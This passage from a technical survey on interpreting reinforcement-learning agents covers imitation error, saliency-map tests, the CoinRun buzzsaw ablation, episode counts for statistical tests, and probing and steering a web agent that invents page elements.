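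Ross and colleagues proposed an algorithm called DAgger to keep the error rate low in the states that the copy itself reaches. The expert labels those states, much as the teacher did for the air-hockey students. For agents that discount future rewards, $1/(1-\gamma)$ replaces the episode length. It is 1,000 steps for the CoinRun agent, whose discount is 0.999. *Error Bounds of Imitating Policies and Environments* (2020) derives a bound that grows with the square of this quantity.

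Later theory has qualified these results. According to *Toward the Fundamental Limits of Imitation Learning* (2020), asking the expert for labels during training doesn't help in the worst case. Foster, Block and Misra (2024), in *Is Behavior Cloning All You Need?*, show that copying from recordings alone can work better than the classical bound suggests. If the expert is deterministic and the copy uses the same network at every step, training on the log loss $-\log \pi_\theta(a \mid s)$ guarantees that the reward lost by copying grows at most in proportion to the episode length, not its square. In their experiments with a simulated walking robot and the Atari game BeamRider, the copies fell no further behind their experts in long episodes than in short ones when rewards were scaled for length.

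This result is more reassuring for distilled copies than for simplified explanations. Foster and colleagues mainly analyse copies that can represent the expert exactly. A small decision tree usually can't do that for a deep network, however many episodes it learns from.

Compounding error can occur in any network whose outputs affect its later inputs. Reinforcement learning is not the cause, because the error also occurs in networks trained to imitate recordings, which is ordinary supervised learning.

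### Two agents with the same training data

In 1963, the psychologists Held and Hein coupled pairs of young animals so that both saw the same things but only one controlled where they went. Only the animal in control developed normal vision. Ostrovski, Castro and Dabney (2021), in *The Difficulty of Passive Learning in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, ran a similar experiment with Q-learning agents for Atari games. An active agent played and learned as usual. A passive agent, whose network had different starting weights, trained on the same batches in the same order but never chose an action during training.

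The passive agents generally played far worse. The two networks tended to give similar values to the actions that the active agent usually took, but less similar values to other actions. After 100 million steps, the networks gave different actions the highest value in more than 75% of states, on average across 57 games.

That figure should be interpreted with some caution. Two active agents with different starting weights would probably also disagree in many states, because several actions often have almost the same value. The poor scores are better evidence that the disagreements mattered. Pong was an exception, and Ostrovski and colleagues point out that many actions in that game have no irreversible consequences.

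A network can fit the recorded data well and still lead an agent to act badly, because the agent takes the action with the highest estimate. Suppose that in some state going left is worth 10 and going right is worth 6, and that the active agent goes left 99% of the time. The passive agent's network correctly estimates 10 for left but estimates 11 for right. Going right makes up only 1% of the data, so the average error is 0.05, yet the passive agent will go right every time. If the active agent's network made the same error, the agent would go right, receive less than the estimate and correct it. The passive agent can't correct the error this way because it learns only from the active agent's actions.

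The team changed the experiment in several ways to find the cause, mostly using four games.

| Change to the experiment | Result for the passive agent |
|---|---|
| Training targets come from the active agent's network | Still fails in all but the easiest games |
| Active agent takes more random actions | Does substantially better relative to the active agent |
| Passive network copies all the active network's action values | Gap shrinks greatly and closes in some games |
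| Passive agent trains only its last layer and shares the rest | Plays about as well as the active agent |
| 10–20% of its training data come from its own play | Gap shrinks substantially |
| 50% of its training data come from its own play | Gap disappears |

In the forked version, both agents began with the same trained network, which already played well. The active agent stopped learning but kept producing data, and the passive copy continued to train on those data. Although the copy was learning from the play of a network identical to the one it started with, its performance collapsed quickly in all but the easiest games.

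The team also replaced Q-learning's self-referential targets with the returns that the frozen agent had actually obtained, and trained the forked copy to predict them by plain regression. The copy's prediction error fell, but its play collapsed. A copy started from fresh weights also learned to predict the returns, but never played better than a random agent. So the self-referential targets made things worse in the original experiment, but they can't be the main cause of the poor play. Ostrovski and colleagues blame the combination of a flexible network and data that contain too few examples of the actions the network might later choose.

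These experiments were about learning, but for interpretability it seems safe to infer that a substitute may match an agent on recorded data and still behave differently when it takes control. The risk is greatest if the comparison covers only the actions the agent took, since the passive networks matched the active ones best on those actions. Comparing the outputs for every action is a stricter test, and training on all of those outputs also produced much better copies. But some of those copies still played worse than the originals, so the comparison should also include states that the substitute reaches by itself.

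How far this applies depends on the substitute. All the tandem experiments used Q-learning agents, which can change their behaviour completely when one action's estimated value overtakes another's. A substitute that reproduces action probabilities may be less fragile. A network running on a sparse autoencoder's reconstructions keeps most of the agent's original weights, much like the passive agent that trained only its last layer. These differences are reasons not to expect failures as severe as those in the tandem experiments, though they don't guarantee that the substitute will behave like the agent.

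### Testing explanations from saliency maps

People often use pictures of single decisions to explain an agent's behaviour over many steps. To make one common kind of saliency map, researchers blur a small patch of the screen, measure how much the network's output changes, and repeat this across the image. Patches that change the output a lot appear bright. The map shows effects on one decision with the state held fixed. The blurred screens are also images that the game would never produce.

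Atrey, Clary and Jensen (2019), in *Exploratory Not Explanatory*, examined how researchers used saliency maps. They surveyed 90 papers and found 46 claims, in 11 of the papers, that used the maps as evidence about an agent. Forty of the claims went beyond what the agent was focusing on and offered an explanation of what it had learned. Only three came with further experimental evidence.

The team then tested three claims of this kind by changing the game instead of the pixels. They used ToyBox, which has versions of several Atari games that let researchers set the position of every object and then draw a normal screen. A good test changes the game while preserving the concept in question. For example, if all the bricks in Breakout shift sideways, a tunnel through them moves too, but the tunnel is still there. The team used an actor-critic method to train one agent for Breakout and one for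 Amidar, a maze game resembling Pac-Man, and made three types of saliency map for each.

A well-known claim about Breakout is that agents learn to aim the ball at a tunnel in the bricks, so that it bounces around behind them. The saliency map was bright around the tunnel, but the brightness depended heavily on the tunnel's location, so it was poor evidence that the agent had a general concept of a tunnel. If the agent had recognised tunnels in general, the bright area should have moved with the tunnel. Instead, shifting the bricks to the left made the map less bright around the tunnel, and shifting them to the right made it brighter. Moving the ball and paddle as well didn't restore the original pattern. This test measured where the map was bright, not where the agent sent the ball, so the agent could still have been aiming at some tunnels.

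In Amidar, the displayed score was often as bright on the map as the player's own character. The team suspected that the agent used the score to tell where it was on its route, because the game is deterministic and the same score tends to come up at the same point. They tried resetting the displayed score to zero at intervals, replacing it with random numbers, fixing it, and making it count down. All four changes affected how much reward the agent collected, often because it died earlier. The score therefore did influence the agent, as the map had suggested.

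But the map didn't show what that influence was. The score stayed about equally bright under interventions that harmed the agent to very different degrees. The correlations between the change in brightness and the change in reward were only 0.04 to 0.27, and only one was statistically significant. The experiment also doesn't establish that the agent used the score to find its way, since unfamiliar numbers could have disrupted the network for other reasons.

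The third claim was that the Amidar agent recognises nearby enemies. It was based on the impression of people watching the game, to whom enemies seemed to become brighter as they approached. Over 1,000 frames, the team found no consistent relationship between an enemy's brightness and its distance from the player. One of the five enemies showed a weak correlation in the expected direction (−0.28), but this fell to almost zero (−0.03) when the team moved that enemy closer or further away.

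None of the three explanations was fully confirmed, and only the influence of the displayed score received clear support. Atrey and colleagues conclude that saliency maps are useful for finding hypotheses but not for establishing them. Their evidence comes from two games, one training method and claims they selected themselves, so it can't show what proportion of the 46 published claims are wrong. It does show that plausible claims can fail easy tests, and that hardly anyone had been running them. By removing the buzzsaw feature, Hilton and colleagues provided the kind of evidence that most of the 46 claims lacked.

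Rudin and colleagues accept the conclusion and see it as another reason to build readable policies from the start, since explanations added after training are often incorrect or incomplete in supervised learning too. But one can accept the argument against saliency maps without rejecting every explanation made after training. Intervening on the game also explains a trained agent, and it can expose a wrong explanation.

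*Benchmarking Perturbation-based Saliency Maps for Explaining Atari Agents* (2021) compares the faithfulness of several methods and applies what it describes as the first sanity checks of maps made by altering the input. Such checks usually scramble the network's weights and test whether the map changes, since a map that stays the same can't depend on what the network has learned. A method could pass both tests and still lead people to false explanations of behaviour. In Amidar, the map correctly showed that the score mattered, but it would have been a mistake to use the map's brightness to predict how the agent would play.

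Atrey and colleagues warn that repeated interventions on a game would not work well for agents with memory. If a researcher moves an enemy, the agent's memory may still hold the old position, so its reaction could reflect that conflict rather than how it normally deals with enemies.

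## What data and how many episodes does it take to test an explanation?

An agent has no fixed test set, so a researcher testing an explanation has to choose a policy, let it act and record what happens. The choice of policy affects the result, because a good agent's play contains few failures and random play rarely gets as far.

### Recording states for an agent with memory

A recurrent agent's activations depend on what it has already seen in the episode, so researchers can't show it recorded pictures in any order, as they can with a network without memory. Schlegel and colleagues conclude that test data for such agents must consist of coherent trajectories that the agent might experience. Researchers therefore have to choose policies that together cover enough of the ways the agent and its environment can interact.

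One small analysis of this kind used Ring World, a circle of ten positions of which only one looks different from the rest. To predict when it will next see that position, a network has to remember how far it has moved. After training, the researchers recorded the network's memory for another 1,000 steps, mapped it in two dimensions with t-SNE, and looked for ten clusters, one for each position.

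Random movement covers a ring of ten positions easily but explores larger environments poorly. An agent that steps forwards or backwards at random takes about 100 steps to get 10 squares along a corridor and about 10,000 to get 100 squares along. Schlegel and colleagues warn that random data could leave large parts of a bigger environment unseen. They also point out that many analysis tools require the correct output at each moment, which can be extremely hard to find for an agent choosing actions.

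The number of recorded states can also be misleading. Twenty rollouts of 500 steps give 10,000 states, but neighbouring states are nearly identical. If a rollout contains $m$ states and the measured quantity has an average correlation of $\rho$ between states of the same rollout, then $N$ states are worth only about

$$N_{\text{eff}} = \frac{N}{1 + (m-1)\rho}$$

independent ones. With $\rho = 0.1$, the 10,000 states are worth about 200. For the same reason, a researcher who trains a probe should put each rollout entirely in the training set or entirely in the test set. Otherwise the test set will contain near-copies of training states, and the probe will look better than it is.

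### Same action or same return?

One way to test a simpler substitute for an agent is to count how often the two choose the same action in a set of states. Another is to let the substitute play and compare its return with the agent's.

These tests can give opposite results. *Interpret Policies in Deep Reinforcement Learning using SILVER with RL-Guided Labeling* (2025) reports both action agreement and game scores for substitutes that imitate Atari agents. In Ms. Pac-Man, a logistic regression agreed with a PPO agent on 82.9% of actions but played badly. In Road Runner, a decision tree agreed with a DQN agent on only 54.7% of actions but scored slightly higher than the agent. Many actions in these games make little difference, so a substitute can disagree with the agent often and still play well. It can also play badly if it disagrees rarely but in the states where the choice of action matters.

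High agreement can also be trivial. *ReShap* (2026) reports both agreement and return for three types of substitute, but has no agreement figure for logistic regressions that imitate one actor-critic agent in Ms. Pac-Man and Road Runner. The recorded rollouts contained fewer than two distinct actions, so there was nothing to classify. A rule that always predicts the same action would have agreed with that agent perfectly. Less extremely, if an agent goes right in 80% of states, a substitute with 83% agreement improves on the rule "always go right" by only 3 of a possible 20 percentage points.

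*Leveraging Reward Consistency for Interpretable Feature Discovery in Reinforcement Learning* (Yang, Wang and colleagues, 2023) objects to action matching on principle, arguing that it explains the network rather than the agent, because the agent was trained to get results and not to take particular actions. A car may avoid an oncoming vehicle equally well by moving left by 0.12 or by 0.15, but an explanation that must reproduce the exact number will include details that don't matter. The same action can also serve different purposes. An agent may move right to catch one ball or to avoid another, and action matching would give the same explanation for both.

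Their alternative is a mask $m$ that dims parts of the picture $s$. The agent chooses an action $a$ from the full picture and an action $\tilde a$ from the masked one. A second network learns to produce masks that maximise

$$-D\big(R(s,a),\, R(s,\tilde a)\big) - \alpha \lVert m \rVert_1$$

where $D$ measures how far apart the two rewards are, and the last term favours masks that leave little visible. Since the reward comes from the game, the team can't compute its gradient and trains the mask network with PPO.

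They compared this method with action matching in Duckietown, a driving simulator that rewards speed and keeping to the right side of the lane. Action matching highlighted the left white line, the middle yellow line and the right white line on the road. Reward matching highlighted only the right white line, unless the left one was the only line in view. The team then removed the lines one at a time and measured the agent's return across 100 random seeds. Removing the yellow line hardly changed the return, removing the left line reduced it slightly, and removing the right line reduced it sharply.

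Yang and colleagues call the attention to the yellow line redundant. A variant that matched actions but was otherwise trained like their own method again highlighted the line, so the cause was the matching criterion rather than the training method. But their last experiment suggests that the line does affect the agent. The actions chosen from masked and unmasked pictures differed more when the team removed the yellow line and less when they added two more. The team infers that the line helps determine the car's exact position and therefore its exact steering. If so, action matching correctly identified something the network uses, although the agent can do without it.

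Reward matching also has problems when rewards are rare. In Pong, only 1.36% of steps bring a nonzero reward. On most other steps, a completely black picture would lead to the same immediate reward as the full one, so comparing rewards doesn't show what the agent needs to see. Yang and colleagues offer a version that compares rewards over several steps, which helps if the consequences arrive within that time. On three Atari games, agents that saw only the masked pictures also scored about the same with either type of matching, for example 738 and 740 in Space Invaders. The evidence against action matching therefore comes mainly from one driving simulator.

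A substitute policy can earn exactly the same return as the agent without explaining how the agent works. Akrour and colleagues note that a simple policy may need a very different strategy from a complex one, such as crawling instead of running. A crawling policy that covers the same distance as a running one would pass a test of return, but we couldn't learn from it how the running policy works.

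In *Evaluating Interpretable Reinforcement Learning by Distilling Policies into Programs*, Kohler, Delfosse and colleagues (2025) mostly want readable policies that perform well, so return is the right measure for them. They took trained networks from a public collection and had 15 types of small policy imitate them, including linear formulas, decision trees and tiny networks, which produced about 40,000 policies. They scored each policy by its average return over 100 episodes, on a scale where a random agent gets 0 and the original network gets 1.

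To measure readability without human readers, the team rewrote every policy as a plain sequence of Python operations. They then recorded how long the program took to choose an action, which stands for the effort of working out one decision by hand, and how many bytes it occupied, which stands for the effort of reading all of it. One program, for a car that must rock back and forth to get out of a valley, computes three scores from the car's position $x$ and velocity $v$ and takes the action with the highest score:

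$$\begin{aligned}
\text{push left:}\quad & 0.969x - 30.830v + 0.575\\
\text{don't push:}\quad & -0.205x + 22.592v - 0.630\\
\text{push right:}\quad & -0.763x + 8.237v + 0.054
\end{aligned}$$

At $x = -0.5$ and $v = 0.02$, the scores are −0.53, −0.08 and 0.60, so the program pushes right. With $v = -0.02$ they are 0.71, −0.98 and 0.27, and it pushes left. In both cases it pushes in the direction the car is already moving.

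No type of policy was best everywhere. A tree gave the best trade-off between score and readability in Pong, a small network did so in a moon-landing task, and none of the small policies solved Seaquest, where the state consists of 180 numbers. A high score doesn't show that the original network works like the program. To claim that, the team would also have to compare the network's actions with the program's, preferably in states the program reaches by itself, since small disagreements can compound.

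A compromise between the two tests could borrow from one of their imitation methods, which weights each state by its value minus the value of the worst available action. This concentrates training on states where a mistake can do the most harm. If an evaluation used the same weights, a disagreement on open ground would count for almost nothing compared with one in front of a pit.

### Removing the buzzsaw detector from CoinRun

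When an explanation says what a particular feature does, researchers can test it by removing the feature and checking for the specific failure that this should cause. Hilton and colleagues did this with the buzzsaw detector in their CoinRun agent. The detector is a direction $v$ in the 32 channels of the third convolutional layer. To remove it, they used the projection

$$P = I - \frac{v v^\top}{\lVert v \rVert^2}$$

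which subtracts the part of an activation vector that lies along $v$ and leaves the rest unchanged. In a layer with only two channels, with $v = (0.6, 0.8)$ and activations of $(5, 5)$, the part along $v$ is $7 \times (0.6, 0.8) = (4.2, 5.6)$, and the projection leaves $(0.8, -0.6)$.

They applied $P$ to the weights of the next layer, so that this layer no longer received any input along $v$. Since $v$ was close to a single channel, the edit was almost the same as zeroing all the weights from that channel. They made a second edited network without the detector for enemies moving left, and ran each network on 10,000 levels. The table gives the percentage of levels that the agent failed, by what it collided with.

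| Network | Buzzsaw | Enemy moving left | Enemy moving right | Several or other |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 0.37 | 0.16 | 0.12 | 0.08 |
| Without the buzzsaw feature | 12.76 | 0.16 | 0.08 | 0.05 |
| Without the left-moving enemy feature | 0.36 | 4.69 | 0.97 | 0.07 |
| Original, with invisible buzzsaws | 32.20 | 0.05 | 0.05 | 0.05 |

Sorting failures by cause tests the explanation much better than total return does. After the first edit, the share of levels failed for any reason rose from 0.73% to 13.05%, but many kinds of damage could have caused that. Only the breakdown shows that almost all the new failures were collisions with buzzsaws. The second edit serves as a control, because it removed a different feature and left buzzsaw failures unchanged.

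The last row shows that the explanation is incomplete. If the feature were the network's only way to detect buzzsaws, removing it should have done as much harm as making the saws invisible. Removing it raised buzzsaw failures by 12.4 percentage points, about 39% of the 31.8-point increase caused by invisible saws. Hilton and colleagues conclude that the network has other ways to detect saws. These must also run through the third layer, since the network has no connections that skip layers. Repeating the edit produced about 50% of the invisible-saw increase before the agent's other abilities began to decline.

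Removing the detector for left-moving enemies also raised collisions with right-moving enemies from 0.12% to 0.97%, or from 12 levels to 97. Hilton and colleagues still describe their edits as targeted, and note that enemies can change direction. The rise could have come from enemies that the agent failed to notice as they moved left, and that turned around just before the collision. It could also have occurred because the removed feature helps detect enemies in general. Recording each enemy's direction over the second before the collision would help distinguish these explanations.

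The columns are also not independent, because an agent that dies at a buzzsaw can't run into an enemy later in the level. This may partly explain why failures from other causes fell from 0.36% to 0.15% when the saws were invisible. An edit that makes an agent die early can therefore hide damage to abilities it would have needed later.

### How many episodes are enough?

Hilton and colleagues needed far fewer than 10,000 levels to detect the main effect of the buzzsaw edit, but small side effects need large samples. If an intervention changes the failure rate from $p_1$ to $p_2$, the number of episodes required in each condition is about

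$$n = \frac{(1.96 + 0.84)^2\,\big[p_1(1-p_1) + p_2(1-p_2)\big]}{(p_2 - p_1)^2}$$

The 1.96 corresponds to a 5% risk of reporting an effect that doesn't exist, and the 0.84 to an 80% chance of detecting one that does.

| Failure rate without and with the intervention | Episodes per condition |
|---|---|
| 0.37% and 12.76% (the buzzsaw edit) | Fewer than 100 |
| 5% and 10% | 430 |
| 0.5% and 1% | 4,700 |
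| 0.5% and 0.6% | 86,000 |

A good agent takes many episodes to test because it rarely fails. Detecting a rise in its failure rate from 0.5% to 1% takes eleven times as many episodes as detecting a rise from 5% to 10%, although both are a doubling. With 100 episodes per condition, a researcher could reliably detect a rise from 5% to about 17%, but not a much smaller one.

Even 10,000 levels are not enough to rule out every side effect. Hilton and colleagues found that collisions with left-moving enemies stayed at 0.16% after the buzzsaw edit. A test of that size had an 80% chance of detecting a rise to about 0.36%. If the edit had made these collisions one and a half times as common, the test would probably have missed it.

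Testing many features takes even more episodes. With 20 interventions, one shared control condition and 4,700 episodes each, a researcher needs about 99,000 episodes, or roughly 49 million decisions if an episode lasts 500 steps. Even if none of the 20 interventions had any effect, on average one would still appear to. The simplest correction is to divide the 5% false-positive risk by 20, which raises the requirement to about 8,900 episodes per condition.

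Researchers need fewer episodes if they start each one where the feature should matter, for example just before a buzzsaw. The agent fails more often from these starting points, so a smaller sample is enough, but the measured failure rates no longer describe ordinary play. If the agent has memory, the researcher also has to play through the earlier part of the level so that the memory contains what it normally would.

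### Using the same random seeds

Some levels are harder than others. If the intact and the edited agent play different levels, part of the difference between their results comes from the levels. Giving both the same random seeds, and therefore the same levels, removes much of this noise. *FlowCred* (2026), a paper on video generation, states the general formula. With $M$ pairs of runs whose results have variances $\sigma_1^2$ and $\sigma_2^2$ and covariance $\sigma_{12}$, the variance of the average difference is

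$$\frac{\sigma_1^2 + \sigma_2^2 - 2\sigma_{12}}{M}$$

Without shared seeds, the last term in the numerator is zero. If both variances are equal and the results have a correlation of 0.8, shared seeds reduce the number of episodes needed by 80%.

The saving is smaller for rare failures. If the failure rate again rises from 0.5% to 1%, the most favourable case is that the edited agent fails on every level where the intact one fails, and on an equal number of others. Even then, the test takes about 1,560 pairs of episodes, a third of the original 4,700. In practice the two agents' failures will overlap less, because CoinRun agents choose their actions at random from the policy's probabilities. Hilton and colleagues found that unlucky choices contributed to many failures, so the same agent may fail a level once and complete it the next time.

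Shared seeds are also less useful once the two runs have diverged. *When Does Pairing Seeds Reduce Variance?* (2025), which studies an economic simulation with learning agents, shows that the benefit depends on how strongly results from the same seed correlate. If two agents act differently in the first few steps, their runs may share little by the end except the level's layout.

*How to Do Statistical Evaluations in ECE/CS Papers* (2026) recommends a pilot with about ten seeds to estimate how much the paired differences vary. If their standard deviation is $s$ and the smallest difference worth detecting is $\Delta$, the number of pairs needed is about $7.85\, s^2/\Delta^2$. For a game score with $s = 40$ and $\Delta = 10$, this gives 126 pairs. But a pilot of this size is useless for rare failures. An agent that fails 0.5% of the time has a 95% chance of completing all ten episodes, in which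 case the researcher would wrongly conclude that there is no variation.

### One network or every network trained this way?

Each CoinRun test runs the same trained network, or an edited copy of it, on 10,000 levels. The results show what that network does, but another training run with the same settings could produce a network that relies on its buzzsaw detector more, less or not at all.

Training runs can differ a lot even when only the random seed changes. *Deep Reinforcement Learning that Matters* (2017) describes ten runs of one algorithm on a simulated running robot, identical except for the seed. The researchers split the runs into two groups of five and averaged each group, and a standard test found a significant difference between the two learning curves ($p = 0.0016$). Anyone who had changed one setting between the groups would have attributed the difference to that setting. An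 average over five runs can therefore be badly misleading, though a single split can't show how often this happens.

Playing more episodes doesn't solve this problem. If a researcher tests $K$ trained networks on $n$ episodes each, the variance of the overall average is

$$\frac{\sigma_{\text{runs}}^2}{K} + \frac{\sigma_{\text{episodes}}^2}{K n}$$

and increasing $n$ reduces only the second term. Suppose the failure rate is around 10% and varies between training runs with a standard deviation of 3 percentage points. With 10,000 episodes from a single network, the uncertainty about the average for this training method is still 3 points. The same 10,000 episodes spread over ten networks reduce it to 1 point, although the researcher then has to train nine more agents.

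*How Many Random Seeds?* (Colas, Sigaud and Oudeyer, 2018) explains how to choose the number of training runs and warns that the usual tests can have higher or lower error rates than expected when the data violate their assumptions. With five runs per group, a standard t-test has an 80% chance of detecting a difference of about two standard deviations between runs. Detecting a difference of one standard deviation with the same probability takes about 17 runs per group. A paired design is usually better for testing an explanation. The researcher makes the same edit in every network and compares each edited network with its own original. This largely cancels out differences in how well the networks play, leaving mainly the variation in the edit's effect. But making the same edit requires finding the corresponding feature in each network, and that feature may be in a different channel or missing.

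An explanation can also depend on which training run is examined. In Ring World, Schlegel and colleagues compared two ways of feeding the last action into the memory. In the simpler design's best run, the memory distinguished the ten positions, although it also separated them strongly by the last action. In that design's median run, the memory didn't separate the positions at all. Showing only the best run would have misrepresented what such networks usually learn.

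Choosing the best of many results also inflates its score. If 50 equally good policies each play 100 episodes, and episode scores have a standard deviation of 40 points, the highest average will be about 9 points too high through luck. Kohler and colleagues avoid this by rerunning the best policy of each type on 100 new episodes and reporting the new scores.

They also summarise groups of policies with the interquartile mean, which drops the lowest and highest quarters of the scores and averages the rest. They compute it and confidence intervals with rliable, a software library Agarwal and colleagues introduced in 2021. The interquartile mean works well for comparing typical performance because one lucky or failed training run can't dominate it, but it is a poor choice for testing explanations of rare failures. If it were applied to the individual levels in the CoinRun test, both the original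 network and the one without the buzzsaw feature would have a success rate of 100%, because all the failed levels would be in the lowest quarter.

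## Which obstacles remain when the agent is a language model?

A language model agent has some advantages for interpretability that the CoinRun agent lacked. Its developers first train it on a huge variety of text, which should meet the diversity hypothesis's condition far better than a game with 100 levels. The text also contains words for most of the concepts a researcher might look for. The model's memory is easier to inspect too, because at each step it typically receives a prompt with the task, the current observation and a record of earlier steps. Researchers who save these prompts can rerun the model on them in any order and get the same activations.

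The feedback loop, the long horizon and the computation needed to run whole episodes remain obstacles. *From Actions to Understanding* (2026) trains probes to distinguish successful steps from failing ones, because the final outcome of a run often doesn't show where the agent's representations began to go wrong. To score a step, it draws on a method that samples many continuations from that step. With 20 continuations per step, labelling a 30-step run would take 600 further runs.

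### A web agent that invents search boxes

*Can Mechanistic Interpretability Help Explain LLM Agent Failures?* (Aghzal, Geva and colleagues, 2026) applied standard interpretability tools to a language model using live websites. The model, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, has about 7 billion weights. At each step it received a simplified version of the page, up to three earlier steps and a list of available actions, and it had to copy one action from the list. When asked to find a 2022 Tesla Model 3 on the website of CarMax, a car dealer, it tried to type into a search box that wasn't on the list. It could have clicked "Shop" instead.

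In 300 episodes of at most ten steps each, the model produced 2,071 actions, and 32.6% of them named page elements that did not exist. Newer and larger models may make this mistake much less often, though the team notes that even frontier models have invented page elements.

A language model's vocabulary helps researchers interpret its activations. The logit lens, one of the team's tools, translates the activations of a middle layer into the word the model would produce if that layer were the last. Before the model invented an action, its later layers favoured words such as "Search", "Find" and "Explore", and layer 24 often favoured the Chinese word for "search". The invented actions seem to have been based on what websites are expected to offer rather than on what this one offered. The CoinRun agent's activations can't be translated into words this way because it has no such output vocabulary.

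Aghzal and colleagues did not use reinforcement learning to train the model on the web task, so their results, like those for the robot policies, are mainly evidence about acting in a loop.

### Predicting the error and correcting it

The team trained linear probes to predict whether the next action would be invented, using the activations at the end of the prompt, before the model had written anything. They kept each episode entirely in the training, development or test set. The best probe, in layer 18 of 28, had an AUC of 0.80. AUC, which Rogers and colleagues also used to test their descriptions, is here the probability that the probe scores an invented action above a valid one. A rule that called every action valid would have an accuracy of 67% but an AUC of 0.5, the same as guessing.

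The probe may partly detect that mistakes are likely on a page, for example because the page has no search box. The study does not include a control classifier that sees only simple properties of the page, which would show how much of the 0.80 this explains.

Aghzal and colleagues conclude that temporal locality fails, which is their term for the assumption that a network encodes a decision at the moment the decision appears in its output. The probe shows that the relevant information is present earlier, but only within the same step, after the model has read the current page and the action list. To show that the decision is fixed a whole step earlier, a probe would have to predict the error from the previous prompt.

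The team then used a probe to change what the model did, a technique called steering. If $w$ contains the probe's weights and $\sigma$ the standard deviation of each activation, the steered activations are

$$x' = x - \alpha\, \frac{w/\sigma}{\lVert w/\sigma \rVert}$$

The minus sign pushes the activations towards the side that the probe associates with valid actions. The most successful direction came from a different probe, in layer 17, at the point where the model starts to name the page element. With $\alpha = 40$, it turned 85% of the invented actions into valid ones and 7% of the valid ones into invented ones. If these rates held for all actions, invented actions would fall from 326 to about 95 per 1,000. Doubling $\alpha$ fixed no errors and broke 97% of valid actions. Steering at the end of the prompt fixed at most 42% of the invented actions.

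The reported percentages are consistent with a test on only 41 invented actions, of which steering would have fixed 35. With so few cases, the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from 72% to 93%. An action also only has to be on the list to count as "valid", so clicking an irrelevant link is a success. The study doesn't report whether the steered agent completed more tasks.

When the team changed the action list from JSON format to a numbered list, the same steering fixed 58% of the errors instead of 85%. It still broke 7% of the valid actions. The direction therefore carries some information about the format as well as the error. Game agents rarely face this problem because the screen layout stays the same, but developers of language-model agents often change their prompts and would have to retest such a correction after each change.

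### Looking for the responsible parts

Researchers who look for circuits usually assume localisability, meaning that a small set of components and input positions within one step accounts for the behaviour. In a language model, the components are mainly attention heads, which bring in information from earlier tokens, and feed-forward blocks, which process each token separately.

Damaging a component of a language model can break its output without reproducing the failure that needs explaining. Aghzal and colleagues started from cases where the model produced a valid action, and tried to make it produce an invalid one by multiplying the output of one feed-forward block by ten or adding noise to one attention head. Most of these changes had little effect. Some did produce invalid actions, but these tended to be garbled strings, whereas the model's natural errors were plausible phrases such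 as "Search make, model, or keyword".

They also tried about 40 combinations of changes to repair the natural errors. The best one tripled the output of all attention heads in layer 22 and halved the output of the feed-forward blocks in layers 22 to 24. It fixed 8.9% of the invented actions and broke 2.4% of the valid ones. Per 1,000 actions, that is 29 repairs and 16 new errors. These figures may overstate the benefit, because they come from the best of the combinations tried.

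These experiments are good evidence that no single component causes the error, but weaker evidence that the error has no simple internal description. Steering along one direction in one layer corrected most cases, and several heads and blocks may contribute to that direction.

The part of the input that caused the error was also hard to find. In cases where the model wrote "Search", the team added noise to its representation of different parts of the prompt. The probability of "Search" was 0.67 with noise on the task description and 0.33 with noise on the action list. The list clearly matters, but this doesn't show which of its properties led to the error.

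In valid steps, adding noise to the list often had no effect. In about half of them, the agent had already used the same page element in an earlier step, so the loop had put a second copy of the name in its history that the agent could copy. A researcher who tested only the list might wrongly conclude that the agent had ignored it.

Activation patching also needs pairs of inputs that differ in one respect. Aghzal and colleagues say that agents violate a further assumption, stationarity, because the page and the history change after every action and no two steps share a comparable baseline. To construct pairs, the team removed the valid action that the model had chosen from the list and ran the model again. It invented an action in only 38% of cases. They then let the original and the altered runs continue:

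| Steps after the change | Same action chosen | Word overlap between the pages |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 28% | 0.52 |
| 2 | 22% | 0.63 |
| 3 | 27% | 0.67 |

The overlap is the number of distinct words that appear on both pages, divided by the number that appear on either. The runs diverged within one step, as one would expect in a closed loop. But live websites also change on their own, and the team doesn't report how similar two unaltered runs would have been.

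The 38% is less of a problem than it looks, because every case that produces the error gives a usable pair of prompts for studying the model's first choice from the shortened list. At that point, the two prompts differ only in the missing entry. Jenner and colleagues kept just 2.5% of their chess puzzles and still learned a lot from patching. Replacing the entry with another of the same length, instead of deleting it, would also keep the rest of the prompt aligned. Any conclusions would apply only to the selected cases, and patching between later steps would remain difficult.

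Finally, the team applied a sparse autoencoder with 131,072 dictionary entries, which others had trained on the same model. The ten entries that differed most between invented and valid actions mostly promoted unrelated words. Aghzal and colleagues suggest that dictionaries trained on text miss features that arise only when a model acts. That may be true, but they examined only the last layer, although steering had worked best in layer 17. A fairer test would be to train one dictionary on ordinary text and another on the agent's transcripts, both for layer 17.

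### Does reinforcement learning change only a few weights?

Comparing a language model before and after reinforcement learning shows what that training changed. *Reinforcement Learning Finetunes Small Subnetworks in Large Language Models* (Mukherjee, Yuan and colleagues, 2025) reports this comparison for published models trained with several algorithms. Reinforcement learning left between 68.5% and 96% of the weights unchanged, while supervised fine-tuning, which trains a model on example answers, left only 6–15% unchanged.

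If 20% of the weights in a 7-billion-weight model change, researchers who study only those weights still have 1.4 billion to examine. The changed weights were also spread over almost all parts of every layer. The changes in each weight matrix had nearly the maximum possible rank, so they can't be reduced exactly to a few directions.

Mukherjee and colleagues retrained two models, updating only the weights that had changed the first time. The retrained models did as well as the originals or better, so training these weights alone was enough to learn the task. The researchers also report that 94% and 90.5% of all weights ended up with the same values as in the originals. These figures overstate how closely the trained weights matched, because they include the frozen weights, which match by construction.

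Supervised learning can also leave most of a model's weights unchanged. When Mukherjee and colleagues used it to train a model on its own filtered answers, 91% of the weights stayed the same. Only about 7% did when they trained a model on preferences between answers unlike its own. They therefore attribute the small share of changed weights mainly to training data that resemble what the model already writes.

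Later work attributes much of this to rounding. Language models usually compute with weights in bfloat16, a 16-bit number format in which a weight $w$ changes visibly only if the update exceeds roughly $|w|/256$. For a weight of 0.02, this threshold is about 0.00008. At a typical learning rate for reinforcement learning, the optimiser Adam moves a weight by about 0.000003 per step, so the weight would change visibly only after about 26 steps in the same direction.

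Miahi and Belilovsky (2026), in *Understanding and Exploiting Weight Update Sparsity for Communication-Efficient Distributed RL*, found that about 99% of the weights receive a nonzero gradient at each step, yet about 99% look unchanged after rounding. They note that Shenfeld, Pari and Agrawal (2025), in *RL's Razor*, saw the effect disappear when they trained entirely in 32-bit precision. *SparseRL-Sync* (2026) also traces the effect to the conversion between number formats, in five training set-ups, including one with agent tasks. The optimiser matters too, as *Do We Need Adam?* (2026) reports that plain gradient descent changes far fewer weights than AdamW, a common version of Adam.

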